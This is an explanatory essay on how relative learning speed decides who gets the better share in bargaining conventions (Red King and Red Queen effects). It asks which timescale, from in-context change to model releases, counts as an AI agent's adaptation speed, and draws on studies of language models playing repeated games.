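# Which timescale counts as an AI agent's adaptation speed when people and AI agents form conventions

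## What happens when two groups that learn at different speeds settle on a split?

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each side follows because it expects the other to follow it. Many conventions set how something is divided, such as a broker's usual commission, the customary tip in a restaurant, or the part of a harvest that a tenant farmer gives the landowner. Such a convention can heavily favour one side and still last a long time, because neither side does better by departing from it alone.

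Economists, biologists and philosophers often study such conventions with the Nash demand game, in which two parties each claim part of a resource. If the claims add up to no more than the whole resource, each party gets what it claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing or very little. With ten units to divide, claims of five and five can become a convention, and so can six and four, or nine and one. A party that expects the other to claim six does best to claim four, and the other, expecting a claim of four, does best to claim six. The rules therefore don't determine which split two groups will settle on.

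How quickly each group changes its behaviour can affect which one gets the better share. In some models the slower-adapting group is more likely to get it (the Red King effect), and in others the faster-adapting group is (the Red Queen effect).

This is hard to apply to AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks and deal with people or other programs. Language models do form conventions. In an experiment described in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of models described abstract figures to each other in repeated blocks, and their accuracy rose from 56 per cent at the start to 99 per cent by the fourth block. But an agent changes at several rates, and it is unclear which of them is its speed. Within a conversation, a model's behaviour shifts in response to the text it is given, while its weights, the numerical parameters set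 by training, stay the same. With online learning, a developer frequently updates a deployed model's weights from its current use. With fine-tuning, a developer occasionally trains an existing model further on chosen data or rewards. At a release, the developer replaces the deployed model with a new version. An agent may therefore change its offers within minutes but, by another measure, not change until the next release.

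The models of the two effects come from research on species and human social groups. Applying their notion of speed to AI agents is a further step that requires understanding what speed does in the models.

### The insist/yield game

In *The Red King Effect* (2003), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann concluded that when two species benefit each other, the one that evolves more slowly is likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits. Their standard example was ants and the caterpillars of certain butterflies. The ants protect the caterpillars from parasites, and the caterpillars feed the ants a sugary secretion. Both gain, but the split isn't fixed, because the caterpillars could offer more food or less. The usual expectation was that faster evolution is an advantage, as in contests between hosts and parasites. Biologists had long used the Red Queen as an image for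 that advantage, because she tells Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass* that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place. Bergstrom and Lachmann named the opposite case the Red King.

Their model uses a game with only two strategies, to insist or to yield. The table gives what a party earns in each case.

| | The other party insists | The other party yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A party that insists** | 0 | 2 |
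| **A party that yields** | 1 | k |

The number k, which lies between 0 and 2, is what each of two yielders gets when they meet. O'Connor (2017) points out in *The Cultural Red King Effect* that at k = 1 this is a small version of the Nash demand game, in which two players divide three units and each claims either two or one. Two insisters claim four units in total and get nothing, while two yielders claim one unit each and leave the third unclaimed. If k is 1.5, two yielders also share the leftover unit. If k is below 1, two yielders do worse than either would by yielding to an insister. That can happen in a division of labour, when both partners take the less attractive job and the other job is left undone.

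For any k in this range, the game has two stable conventions. In one, group 1 insists and group 2 yields, and in the other the roles are reversed. Insisting is the better response to a yielder (2 is more than k), and yielding is the better response to an insister (1 is more than 0), so nobody gains by breaking either convention. Each group prefers the convention in which it insists.

To see how the groups get there, suppose that members of group 1 only ever meet members of group 2. Let x be the share of group 1 that insists and y the share of group 2 that insists. A member of group 1 who insists meets a yielder with probability 1 − y and earns 2(1 − y) on average. A member who yields earns y + k(1 − y). Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the advantage of insisting, (2 − k) − (3 − k)y. The replicator equations, the most common model of selection in evolutionary game theory,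 then let a strategy spread in proportion to how far it outperforms the average of its group:

x′ = r1 · x(1 − x) · [(2 − k) − (3 − k)y]

y′ = r2 · y(1 − y) · [(2 − k) − (3 − k)x]

Here x′ and y′ are the rates at which the two shares change over time. The bracket is the advantage of insisting, which depends only on what the other group does. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone in the group behaves alike and fastest when the group is evenly divided. The constants r1 and r2 are the speeds of the two groups, and a group with a rate of zero never changes. The equations describe reproduction in species, but O'Connor explains that researchers usually read them as imitation in humans, with people copying successful members of their own group.

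Setting the bracket to zero gives a threshold, (2 − k)/(3 − k). Insisting has the higher payoff and spreads when the share of insisters in the other group is below this threshold, and yielding does when the share is above it. A group's own learning speed affects how fast its share of insisters changes, but not whether that share is rising or falling at a given moment.

### Two runs from the same starting point

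Suppose half of each group insists at the start and group 2 adapts three times as fast as group 1 (r1 = 1, r2 = 3).

The first case is k = 1.5, where the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or one third. At the start, insisting earns 1 on average and yielding earns 1.25, so both groups move towards yielding. The share of insisters initially falls at a rate of 0.0625 per unit of time in group 1 and three times as fast, 0.1875, in group 2. The fast group is therefore the first to fall below one third, when about 47 per cent of the slow group still insist. Insisting is now the better choice for the slow group, because fewer than a third of the people they meet insist, and its share of insisters starts to rise. The fast group still faces far more than a third of insisters, so it keeps moving towards yielding. In the end everyone in group 1 insists and everyone in group 2 yields. The slow group earns 2 per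 encounter and the fast group 1, which is a Red King effect.

If k, the payoff when two yielders meet, is lowered to 0.5 and everything else stays as in the previous run, the threshold rises to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. At first, insisting still earns 1 on average but yielding earns only 0.75, so both groups drift towards insisting. Again the fast group reaches the threshold first. When it passes 0.6, about 52 per cent of the slow group insist, but yielding now pays them more, so they turn back. The fast group continues and ends up insisting, earning 2 per encounter to the slow group's 1. This advantage for the faster learners is a Red Queen effect.

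(The percentages at the turning points come from a quantity that stays constant along every path: r2·F(x) − r1·F(y), where F(z) = (2 − k)·ln z + ln(1 − z) and ln is the natural logarithm.)

In both runs, the fast group commits first to whichever strategy currently has the higher payoff, and the slow group then adapts to it. Learning quickly therefore helps when that strategy is to insist and hurts when it is to yield.

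### Basins of attraction

To see how often each group wins, modellers look at all possible starting points together. These form a square, with x running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and y from 0 to 1 up the side. From almost every point, the equations lead to one of the two conventions. The set of starting points that lead to a given convention is its basin of attraction. When the groups learn at the same speed, the group that begins with more insisters ends up insisting, so the boundary between the basins is the diagonal of the square and each basin covers exactly half. A difference in speed bends the boundary, so that one basin grows and the other shrinks.

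Gokhale and Traulsen (2012), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, explain whether the fast or the slow group does better by dividing the square of possible starting points into four rectangles at the threshold. In two of them, one group starts above the threshold and the other below. The groups then move towards opposite strategies, and their speeds don't affect where they end. Speed matters only in the other two rectangles. If both groups start above the threshold, both move towards yielding at first, and the slow group tends to win. If both start below it, both move towards insisting at first, and the fast group tends to win. Which group does better over the whole square depends on which of these two rectangles is larger.

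At k = 1.5, both groups are above the threshold in four ninths of the square and below it in one ninth, so the slow group has the advantage. With a threefold difference in speed, the basin of its preferred convention covers about 56 per cent of the square, compared with 50 per cent at equal speeds. Gokhale and Traulsen show that the slow group's basin is larger still with an eightfold difference. However, even if group 2 adapted infinitely fast, group 1 would win only from starting points where more than a third of its own members insist, which make up two thirds of the square. O'Connor likewise observes that the advantage is bounded in models of this type, because the boundary always passes through the central point where both groups are exactly at the threshold.

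At k = 0.5 the proportions reverse, with the area where both groups are above the threshold shrinking to 16 per cent and the area where both are below it growing to 36 per cent. A very fast opponent could then reduce the slow group's basin to 40 per cent. At k = 1 the two areas are equal, and a difference in speed favours neither side overall. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, also report that Bergstrom and Lachmann's result depends on k. Slower evolution enlarges the basin of a species' preferred outcome when k is above 1 and shrinks it when k is below 1.

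These areas are probabilities only if every starting mix is equally likely, and there may be good reason to doubt that. Suppose k is 1.5, which favours the slow group from an even start, but only a fifth of each group insists at first. Both groups are then below the threshold of one third, so both move towards insisting, and the fast group gets there first and wins. The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) says more generally that the faster species gets the better share if most early encounters are between two generous parties, and the slower species does if most are between two selfish ones.

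The same account gives a reason to expect selfish starts in nature. Each species grows best where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so most individuals will come from places where their own species is mostly selfish. When they spread and meet, selfish parties will often face each other, which favours the slow side. This fits Bergstrom and Lachmann's finding that population structure magnifies the slower species' advantage, and it helps to explain why they called that advantage likely even though the payoffs alone do not guarantee it. Veller and colleagues regard k below 1 as the true mutualism, since only there do both species prefer either convention to a meeting of two yielders. For those payoffs, the slow side has the smaller basin when all starts are equally likely, so the broad claim that slowness is an advantage seems to depend on the argument about starting points. It is doubtful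 that this argument applies to human groups, which do not reproduce in patches.

### Tied hands and thrown steering wheels

Bergstrom and Lachmann's companion chapter (2003), also titled *The Red King Effect*, explains that evolving slowly can help a species because it "effectively ties the hands of a species". A species that cannot change its behaviour quickly is in effect committed to it, and the commitment works like a threat in a negotiation. Lachmann connected this with a known result in economics that a bargainer sometimes does better when unable to make concessions.

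Bergstrom gave a more concrete version in the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002), using the ants and the caterpillars. If the caterpillars offer little food, ants that evolve to leave and look for something better put pressure on the caterpillars to offer more. If the ants do not leave, they will eventually evolve to accept less. How long each side can hold out depends on the rates of evolution, and Bergstrom said that under pressure a fast-evolving species concedes more than a slow one. He was cautious about the effect's importance, calling it one building block of evolutionary theory that needs much more study, and he did not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution as such.

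According to O'Connor, a philosopher of science, a fast-adapting population ends up in the worse of the two conventions because it takes the temporary benefit of accommodating a population that is hardly changing. O'Connor compares it to the driver who swerves in the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but both want above all to avoid a crash. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer change course, and any reasonable opponent will swerve. O'Connor asks whether this effect can help explain why minorities often come off worse in bargaining.

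Schelling's driver is a helpful illustration but differs from the model in two respects. First, the driver throws the wheel away on purpose and wins because the opponent sees it and thinks ahead. In the replicator equations nobody plans or foresees anything, and each group just shifts towards whichever strategy currently has the higher payoff. Second, and more important for the question of speed, the driver is stuck with the demanding course, going straight. Being unable to change helps a bargainer only if it holds them to a high demand. A slow group may equally be stuck with a large share of yielders, and then its slowness commits it to giving way. This happens at k = 0.5, where both groups are learning to insist and the slow one learns later.

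### Three demands instead of two

With only two strategies, the groups cannot settle on an even split, which is an obvious convention. O'Connor therefore also studied a Nash demand game over ten units, in which each side claims a low amount, five, or a high amount, and the low and high amounts add up to ten. The groups can then settle on five each or on either of the two unequal splits.

In 10,000 simulated runs, groups could claim four, five or six, and the faster group adapted up to ten times as quickly as the slower one. The slower group was more likely than the faster one to end up claiming six, and less likely to end up claiming four. When the low claim was below three, the faster group had the advantage instead.

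In O'Connor's explanation, the size of the low claim determines which claims are worth learning at the beginning. Suppose the other group is divided equally among claims of four, five and six. A claim of four always succeeds and earns 4. A claim of five fails only against a claim of six, so it earns 3.33 on average. A claim of six succeeds only against a claim of four and earns 2 on average. A group that learns quickly will therefore move quickly towards claiming four, and high claims will begin to earn more for the slower group, which still has many members claiming five or six. With claims of two, five and eight, the averages are 2, 3.33 and 2.67. The low claim is now the worst of the three, and a fast learner abandons it before the other side does. The even claim earns most in this example, but among the runs that end in an unequal split, the fast group more often gets the larger share.

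As in the game with two strategies, whether the faster or the slower group gets the better share depends on the payoffs and on where the two groups start. In these simulations, relative speed is the number of times the faster group updates for each update of the slower one. The rates r1 and r2 in the equations are more abstract, and Veller and colleagues object that they have no clear biological interpretation.

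## What do the models count as speed?

A species can evolve quickly because its generations are short, because new variants appear often, because success strongly affects who reproduces, or because its population is so large that chance has little effect. The rates r1 and r2 in the replicator equations combine these causes. Veller and colleagues therefore built a model that gives each cause its own parameter. They found that the causes have different effects and that some don't matter in the long run.

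### One replacement at a time

In their model, two finite populations play the insist/yield game against each other. At each time step, one individual in one of the populations reproduces, and its offspring replaces one that dies. All individuals in that population are equally likely to die, but those with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. The offspring usually has its parent's strategy and occasionally, through mutation, the other one. Biologists call this the Moran process.

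Like the replicator equations, the Moran process can describe imitation. A replacement then represents a person swapping their habit for another member's, and a mutation represents a person trying something they haven't copied from anybody.

Four parameters determine how fast a population changes:

- Generation time is the average interval between replacements. If it doubles, each individual's place changes hands half as often.
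- The mutation rate is the probability that a copy differs from the original.
- Selection strength, w, is how much payoffs matter. An individual with payoff π reproduces with a probability proportional to 1 + wπ.
- Population size, N, determines how much chance can do. In a population of ten, a habit that pays badly may take over through a few lucky copies, which is very unlikely in a population of ten thousand.

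Suppose an insister earns 2 and a yielder 1. If the selection strength w is 0.05, their weights are 1.10 and 1.05, so an insister is only about 5 per cent more likely to be copied. If w is 0.5, the weights are 2 and 1.5, and the difference is 33 per cent. Copying is equally frequent in both cases, but payoffs have a much larger effect on who is copied in the second.

Other models of imitation have a similar parameter. In the Fermi rule, a "temperature" sets how much payoffs influence a person's decision to switch. At a high temperature, people switch almost at random. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) shows that the Fermi rule does not lead to the replicator equation even in an infinitely large population, so the equations of the previous section are only one of several ways to describe a group that imitates success.

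In a very large population with a small w, the rate r in the replicator equations is roughly proportional to w divided by the generation time, so a group that copies ten times as often is indistinguishable from one that responds ten times as strongly to payoffs. The two groups behave differently once populations are finite and chance plays a part.

### Four kinds of speed, two time horizons

Over a short period, the finite model behaves much like the replicator equations, and the starting point largely determines which convention the populations reach. Over a much longer period, mutation and chance occasionally move them from one convention to the other, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. A population's success is then measured by the share of time it spends in the convention it prefers.

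Veller and colleagues simulated populations of 50 and examined them after 50 generations and after 50,000. They varied one parameter at a time, giving one population generations ten times as long as the other's, a tenth of the other's mutation rate, or a selection strength of 0.05 while the other's was 0.5. To vary size, they paired a population of 25 with one of 250. They used k = 0.5 and k = 1.5, where k is the payoff each player gets when both yield.

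For comparison, they studied an antagonistic game, in which one side gains when the two strategies match and the other gains when they differ. Hosts and parasites are in roughly this position. The two sides can't settle on a convention, because whichever is losing has a reason to change.

The table gives their results, from simulations for the short run and exact calculations for the long run. Each cell shows whether the faster or the slower side does better.

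| What makes one side faster | Antagonistic, short run | Antagonistic, long run | Small k, short run | Small k, long run | Large k, short run | Large k, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generation time | Faster | Faster | Faster | No effect | Slower | No effect |
| Higher mutation rate | No effect | Faster | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stronger selection | Faster | Faster | Faster | Slower | Slower | Faster |
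| Larger population | Faster | Faster | Faster | Slower | Slower | Faster |

"Small k" means k below 1/(1 + w), which is close to 1 when selection is weak and about 0.87 when w is 0.15.

In antagonistic games, being faster is never a disadvantage. In the insist/yield game, the short-run results match Bergstrom and Lachmann's, and the effect was strongest for selection strength. In the long run, the advantages from selection strength and population size reverse, while those from generation time disappear.

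The long-run results assume that mutations are rare. But when mutations are common and selection is very weak, the side that mutates less does better in the long run if k is below 1 and worse if k is above 1.

### Why the long run reverses the result

Leaving a convention takes two stages. Suppose group 1 insists and group 2 yields. In the first stage, either members of group 1 start to yield, which earns them k instead of 2, or members of group 2 start to insist, which earns them 0 instead of 1. The new strategy earns less, but it can still spread through the whole group by chance, and does so more easily if the group is small or pays little attention to payoffs. The second stage is easy because both groups now use the same strategy, and either would gain by changing. If the group that didn't change first now changes, the convention has flipped.

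When k is 1.5, insisters who start to yield lose 0.5 each in the first stage, while yielders who start to insist lose 1. Insisters in a group under weak selection start to yield more often, and the group thereby gives up the better position. It therefore spends more time in the convention it likes less, which is a Red Queen effect.

When k is 0.5, a player who slips from insisting to yielding loses 1.5, so change usually begins with yielders starting to insist. This benefits the group that responds less to payoffs. When it is getting the smaller share, its members sometimes start insisting even though they lose by it, and the other group then does better by yielding. The more responsive group seldom accepts the temporary loss needed to challenge a convention that is bad for it. The slow group wins here because it occasionally does something unprofitable, so this Red King effect has a different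 cause from the tied hands of the previous section.

Generation time has no such effect because its consequences cancel out. The group that copies more often is usually the one that completes a move into a convention, but usually also the one that slips out of a convention.

Small changes in selection strength can have large effects. With 100 individuals on each side and both selection strengths at 0.15, Veller and colleagues raised one side's strength to 0.16. The ratio of time spent in that side's preferred convention to time spent in the other rose by 35 per cent at k = 1.5 and fell by 30 per cent at k = 0.8. Raising one population from 100 to 105 had an effect of similar size. Both changes had more effect than varying relative mutation rates and generation times across ten orders of magnitude.

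Such a small difference matters because a losing habit has to succeed many times to take over a group. At k = 1.5 and w = 0.15, a yielder among insisters has 0.942 times their chance of reproducing. At w = 0.16, the figure is 0.939. The long-run formula raises these ratios to the power N − 1, here 99, which gives about 0.0028 and 0.0021. The first is 36 per cent larger than the second, close to the 35 per cent in the full model.

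### When the long run never arrives

The same compounding can make the long run take too long to reach. Under strong selection, the time until the populations' starting point stops mattering is roughly proportional to e^(Nw)/(Nwm), where m is the mutation rate. For the small populations in the simulations, with N = 50 and w = 0.05, the long run begins after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. But at w = 0.15, going from 100 individuals to 200 multiplies the waiting time by about 1.6 million.

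Veller and colleagues conclude that large populations under strong selection will in practice move to one convention and stay there, as in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model. The long-run columns are relevant when populations are small, when selection is weak, or when a large population is divided into many small, fairly separate groups.

The reversal also depends on the game. In a version where each side can choose any amount rather than one of two strategies, the same side has the advantage in the short run and the long run. The two sides choose amounts x and y, and both get nothing if these add up to more than 1. Otherwise, the first side gets αx + (1 − α)y and the second gets αy + (1 − α)x. When α is close to 1, each side gets almost exactly what it claimed, as in the Nash demand game, and the faster side has the advantage. When α is small, the slower side does. Veller and colleagues describe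 this work as preliminary, but it is still a reason not to apply the long-run columns to every price negotiation.

### Speed from meeting the other group more often

In human societies, two groups of identical people who learn in the same way can still adapt at different speeds if one group is larger, as Bruner (2019) showed in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*. If a tenth of a population belongs to a minority and people meet at random, about nine in ten of a minority member's encounters are with the majority, while only about one in ten of a majority member's encounters are with the minority. The way people bargain with the other group therefore affects a minority member's total payoff about nine times as much as a majority member's.

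As O'Connor describes the model, each person has one strategy for their own group and another for outsiders, and imitates successful members of their own group. The equations contain no multiplier for speed. The minority adapts to the majority faster than the reverse because more of its members' success depends on encounters between the groups. Bruner concludes that stable arrangements can disadvantage minorities even when nobody is prejudiced and the groups differ only in size.

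Group size has opposite effects in the two models. In Veller and colleagues' model, a small population adapts more slowly because luck interferes with selection. Everyone meets only members of the other population, so size cannot affect how often they meet. In Bruner's model, a small group adapts faster because it meets the other group so often. The groups are infinitely large and differ only in their proportions, so luck has no role. Relative size alone therefore doesn't determine which side adapts faster.

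### Agents who remember a few encounters

O'Connor tested whether the effect survives when agents don't imitate each other. In her simulations, each agent remembers the last few claims it met from each group and makes the claim that would have earned the most against them. Agents start without memories and choose their first claims at random. They play the game from the previous section, with three possible claims on ten units.

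She varied the population from 10 to 100 agents, the larger group's share of it from 50 to 90 per cent, the memory from 2 to 20 encounters, and the low claim from 1 to 4.5. With a low claim of 3, 4 or 4.5, the larger group was more likely to end up with the high claim at every setting she tried. With a low claim of 1 or 2, the smaller group had the advantage, but it was weaker because most runs ended in an even split.

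Minority agents adapt faster here because they meet the other group more often. In a population of 20 agents, 18 belong to the majority, and each agent has a memory of ten encounters with the other group. A minority agent fills that memory after about 11 encounters in total, while a majority agent needs about 95. When the minority has already adjusted to the majority, many majority agents are still acting on one or two encounters with the minority.

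O'Connor found no upper limit on the advantage here, unlike under the replicator equations. With a low claim of 4.5 and a memory of ten, the larger group became nearly certain to get the high claim as its share of the population grew.

The result depends on whether low or high claims are more attractive at the start. When agents could choose any of nine claims from 10 to 90 per cent, the smaller group had a slight advantage. When O'Connor made the agents risk-averse, so that each additional unit was worth less to them than the last, the advantage moved to the larger group. For example, with claims of two, five and eight against an evenly mixed group, a high claim earns more on average than a low one. But under the utility function she used, 3·ln(x + 1), the high claim is worth 2.2 on average and the low claim 3.3, so fast learners abandon high claims first.

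Initial hostility has a similar effect. O'Connor let some agents open with a high claim when they first met someone from the other group. With a low claim of 3 and a majority of 90 per cent, the majority's chance of ending up with the high claim rose from 20 per cent to about 85 per cent as this habit became more common. The minority adapted quickly to aggressive opponents, so it learned to accept less.

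In the insist/yield game, a larger loss from conflict also favours the slower group in the short run. If two insisters each lose an amount c instead of getting nothing, the threshold above which yielding is the better choice becomes (2 − k)/(3 − k + c). With k = 0.5 and c = 0, the threshold is 0.6 and the fast group has the advantage. If c rises to 1, the threshold falls to 0.43, more starting points lead both groups towards yielding at first, and the slow group has the advantage. The advantage switches at c = 1 − k.

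### Why best responders sometimes show no effect

The agents in these simulations choose best responses, but O'Connor reports that Bruner found no effect under a similar-sounding rule, myopic best response. The two rules differ in where agents get their information.

Under myopic best response, a fixed fraction of each group revises its behaviour at any moment and switches to the strategy that is best against the other group's current behaviour. Those who revise respond to the whole population, even if they have met none of its members. The size of a strategy's advantage does not affect how fast it spreads, so both groups adapt at the same speed even though the minority has more at stake.

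O'Connor's agents know only what they have encountered. Those who meet the other group more often get new information about it more often, so they learn faster, even though the size of the payoff difference doesn't affect how quickly they switch. Frequent meetings can speed up learning by increasing what is at stake or by supplying more experience, and a learning rule that ignores both produces no difference in speed.

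A minority's position in a network can also put it at a disadvantage, even if it learns no faster than the majority. In a model by Hannah Rubin and O'Connor, agents occasionally choose the best response to their partners' current behavior. Members of a minority have more partners from the other group on average, so a low claim is more likely to be their best choice when the low amount is above three.

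### Longer memories and more contacts

All agents in O'Connor's simulations had the same memory length. In 1993, the economist Peyton Young studied what happens when one group has access to more past deals than the other. His bargainers sample earlier claims, choose the best reply to that sample, and occasionally make mistakes. In the long run, the group with more information gets the larger share, according to the summary of Young's result in Agastya's *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (1994). O'Connor quotes Young's explanation that better-informed agents are "less likely to respond to mistakes by the other side".

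Suppose buyers and sellers share a sum equally, claims can change in steps of 5 per cent of the total, and some sellers mistakenly claim 55 per cent. A buyer who claims 45 per cent will always succeed, but one who keeps claiming 50 per cent will fail whenever a seller makes this mistake. Claiming 45 per cent becomes at least as good once a tenth of the claims in the buyer's sample of past deals are mistaken. A buyer who samples ten deals may therefore give way after one mistake, while one who samples forty needs to see four. If sellers make this mistake one time in a hundred, the chance that a sample contains enough mistakes is nearly one in ten for a sample of ten and below one in a thousand for a sample of forty.

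If bargainers care only about the average amount they receive, the number of mistakes needed to make a group give way is its sample size times the step, divided by its current share. A group with a large share gives way more easily because it loses more when a negotiation fails. The split that is hardest to upset is the one at which both groups would give way after the same number of mistakes. Their shares are then proportional to their sample sizes, so samples of forty and ten lead to a split of 80 to 20.

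Gallo (2011), in *Bargaining and social structure*, obtained the same kind of result for contacts. In his model, buyers learn about past deals from other buyers they know, and sellers from other sellers they know. People have larger samples when they have more contacts and hear more from each. But every member of a group ends up with the same share, and the least connected members determine it. If most buyers hear about forty deals and a few hear about ten, the whole group bargains as if everyone heard about ten, because those few are the first to concede. Gallo's later laboratory experiment, in *Communication networks in markets*, gave the model some support.

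Gallo also applied the model to New York's Fulton fish market, where Asian buyers paid less than white buyers for the same fish from white sellers. The price difference appeared only after a few hours of trading. Over the same period, prices varied less and less among Asian buyers but not among white buyers. These patterns are consistent with Asian buyers sharing information faster, but the evidence is indirect because Gallo relied on sociological studies and field observations to infer how closely the buyers were connected.

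In these models, a slow group is one that changes little in response to any single encounter. It may still deal with the other side constantly and take in a great deal of information. Its long record makes it steady, which gets it a better share.

### Three tests for a timescale

Speed in these models can mean how often members of a group change, how strongly payoffs influence the change, how much chance affects it, how often the groups meet, or how much weight a new encounter has relative to older ones. Under each meaning, a change must meet three conditions to count as the kind of adaptation that moves a convention.

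The first condition is that a change in behavior persists after the interaction. In a typical round of these games, each party makes one claim and receives its payoff, so learning can only show up in later rounds. A copied habit lasts until another replaces it, and a remembered claim lasts until newer ones do. A bargainer who gave way once and then returned to the old claim would show no lasting change.

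The change must also spread to the rest of the group, because the other side responds to the proportion of insisters it meets, and a single convert barely affects that proportion. The change can spread through imitation, through shared records or, as in O'Connor's simulations, because many agents have similar experiences.

Finally, change counts as speed only if it responds to the payoffs from the bargain. In the models, a shift in a group's habits for unrelated reasons is mutation. Mutation can dislodge a convention, but in the insist/yield game a higher mutation rate mostly gives neither side an advantage.

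None of these papers applies the parameters to AI agents, so this translation is provisional. Generation time would correspond to the update interval, which is the time between changes in an agent's behaviour that pass the three tests. Selection strength would correspond to how much those changes depend on bargaining payoffs. For example, if a developer retrains a model every month to improve its programming, regardless of how its negotiations turn out, the model has a short update interval but almost no selection on bargaining.

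Population size would be the number of agents that vary independently. A million running copies of one model with the same weights and instructions would count as closer to one individual than to a million, because an update to the model changes all of them together. The population is larger if businesses give their copies different instructions or if each copy keeps its own memories.

The people on the other side do vary independently, and there are many of them. If they also respond strongly to payoffs, the waiting-time formula suggests that the long run is too far off to matter in practice, so the short-run columns of the table are the better guide. In those columns, a longer update interval and weaker responsiveness both help when k is large and hurt when it is small.

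The translation is least secure for a single model with no independent variants. The group then has no other variant to imitate, so the Moran process no longer describes how it changes. The developer decides when to change the model and what to reward, so the model adapts to the results of its bargains only to the extent that they influence those decisions.

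## Does adjusting within a conversation make an AI agent a fast learner?

In-context adaptation, a change in a model's behaviour caused by the text in its context, is the quickest change an AI agent makes, so it seems a natural measure of the agent's adaptation speed. But to change a convention, it would have to persist, spread and respond to payoffs.

### How a record of past rounds changes the next move

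In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five language models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programmed strategies. One of the models, GPT-4, also played against people. Before each round, a program gave the model a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs, a record of all earlier rounds and a question about which of two options it chose. The model computed how likely each answer was, and the program took the likelier one. Once both players had chosen, the program added their choices and scores to the record for the next round.

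The model was the same in round six as in round one. Its only information about the earlier rounds was the record, and without it the model would have played round six like an opening round. Akata and colleagues had 195 people play two games each, and reset the prompt between games so that nothing carried over.

Even a short record can have a large effect on an agent's behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected in the first round, even though the opponent cooperated in the other nine. It did return to cooperation when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

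### Reacting to a partner is different from changing a strategy

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does after each possible history of play. GPT-4's policy in the prisoner's dilemma was roughly to cooperate until the other player defected, then defect for the rest of the game. A single defection changed its behaviour but not its policy, so it would start a new game by cooperating again.

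In the evolutionary models, a group learns when the mix of policies among its members changes. Reacting to a partner, however quickly, is part of a policy. A shop may tell its staff to give a discount to anyone who asks twice. The price then drops within a minute in many conversations, while the policy stays the same for years. The customers, rather than the shop, learn when they find out that they should ask twice.

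The insist/yield game shows how this affects each side's share. Suppose a model and a person play ten rounds, and the model insists until the person has insisted n times, then yields from then on. A person who always insists gets nothing for n rounds and then 2 per round, or 2(10 − n) in total. A person who always yields gets 1 per round, or 10 in total. Insisting is therefore worthwhile only if n is less than 5. If the model yields after two rounds, people who have found this out will insist, earning 16 to the model's 8. If it insists for six, they are better off yielding, and the model earns 20 to their 10.

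A model that adjusts quickly within a conversation is therefore easier to influence, even though it has learned nothing. Of the two sides, it is the one whose policy never changes, and its share depends on what that policy commits it to.

In-context adaptation on its own fails two of the three tests. The change lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's context, unless a developer stores a record and puts it back later. It also doesn't spread to other conversations, so a customer who negotiates a lower price in one doesn't affect the thousands of others running on the same model. Whether the change responds to payoffs varies by model.

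The answer is different when the same history stays in the model's context for a long time. Two parties in one long conversation can settle on their own convention, and how fast the model adjusts in that conversation affects which one they settle on. A program may also keep an agent's history as the agent moves from partner to partner, as experimenters do in the naming games below.

### How many rounds does a model need?

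In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. In Akata and colleagues' version, if they match, the player whose favourite they chose earns 10 points and the other earns 7. If they don't match, both earn nothing. The game works like the insist/yield game with k = 0 and slightly different payoffs. Choosing one's own favourite is insisting, choosing the other player's is yielding, and two players who both yield earn nothing. People often solve this game by taking turns.

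GPT-4 did not adjust to its partner in a ten-round game. The partner was a program that alternated between two options, but GPT-4 chose the option worth more points to it in every round, so the players matched only half the time. GPT-4 scored 50 points and the program 35, while each would have scored 85 by taking turns. Changing the wording, the labels or the payoffs made no difference.

Yet GPT-4 could identify the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the other player's next move, it was correct from round five onwards, and from round three if it was only observing the game. When they had it predict the move before each choice, it began taking turns in round five. People scored higher and matched more often against this version than against the ordinary one. An agent can therefore pick up a partner's habit without acting on it, and only its actions affect the partner. A person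 facing the ordinary version did best by giving in every time, which earned 7 points a round instead of none.

The models in this study date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones did better, though unevenly, in the repeated Battle of the Sexes games of *FAIRGAME* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices already matched more often than the others' in the first round, before there was any history to learn from, so adjusting during the game can't explain all of its success.

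In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) directly compare language models with people. They had an opponent change its strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma and counted the rounds each player needed to recover. The best language model needed 3.7 rounds on average, and people needed 5.4.

This is weak evidence. Only ten people took part, and the article is inconsistent about the result. Its abstract describes the models as "rivaling or surpassing human adaptability", but its introduction reports that they adapt less well than humans. Singh and colleagues also conclude that people cooperated more after the switch, but their table gives 62.3 per cent for people and 66.8 per cent for the model. The table also includes a recovery time against opponents that never switched, so it is unclear what recovery time measures.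 At most, the study suggests that a model and a person both adjust to a changed opponent within a few rounds.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In a naming game, agents meet in random pairs, each proposes a name, and both score if the names match. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), with groups of 24 copies of the same language model and a pool of ten letters as names. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Its prompt contained a record of its last five encounters, but no mention that the agent belonged to a group. The researchers shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every encounter.

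With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by the fifteenth population round. Llama 2, the oldest of the four, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of population rounds, though a round contains more encounters in a larger group.

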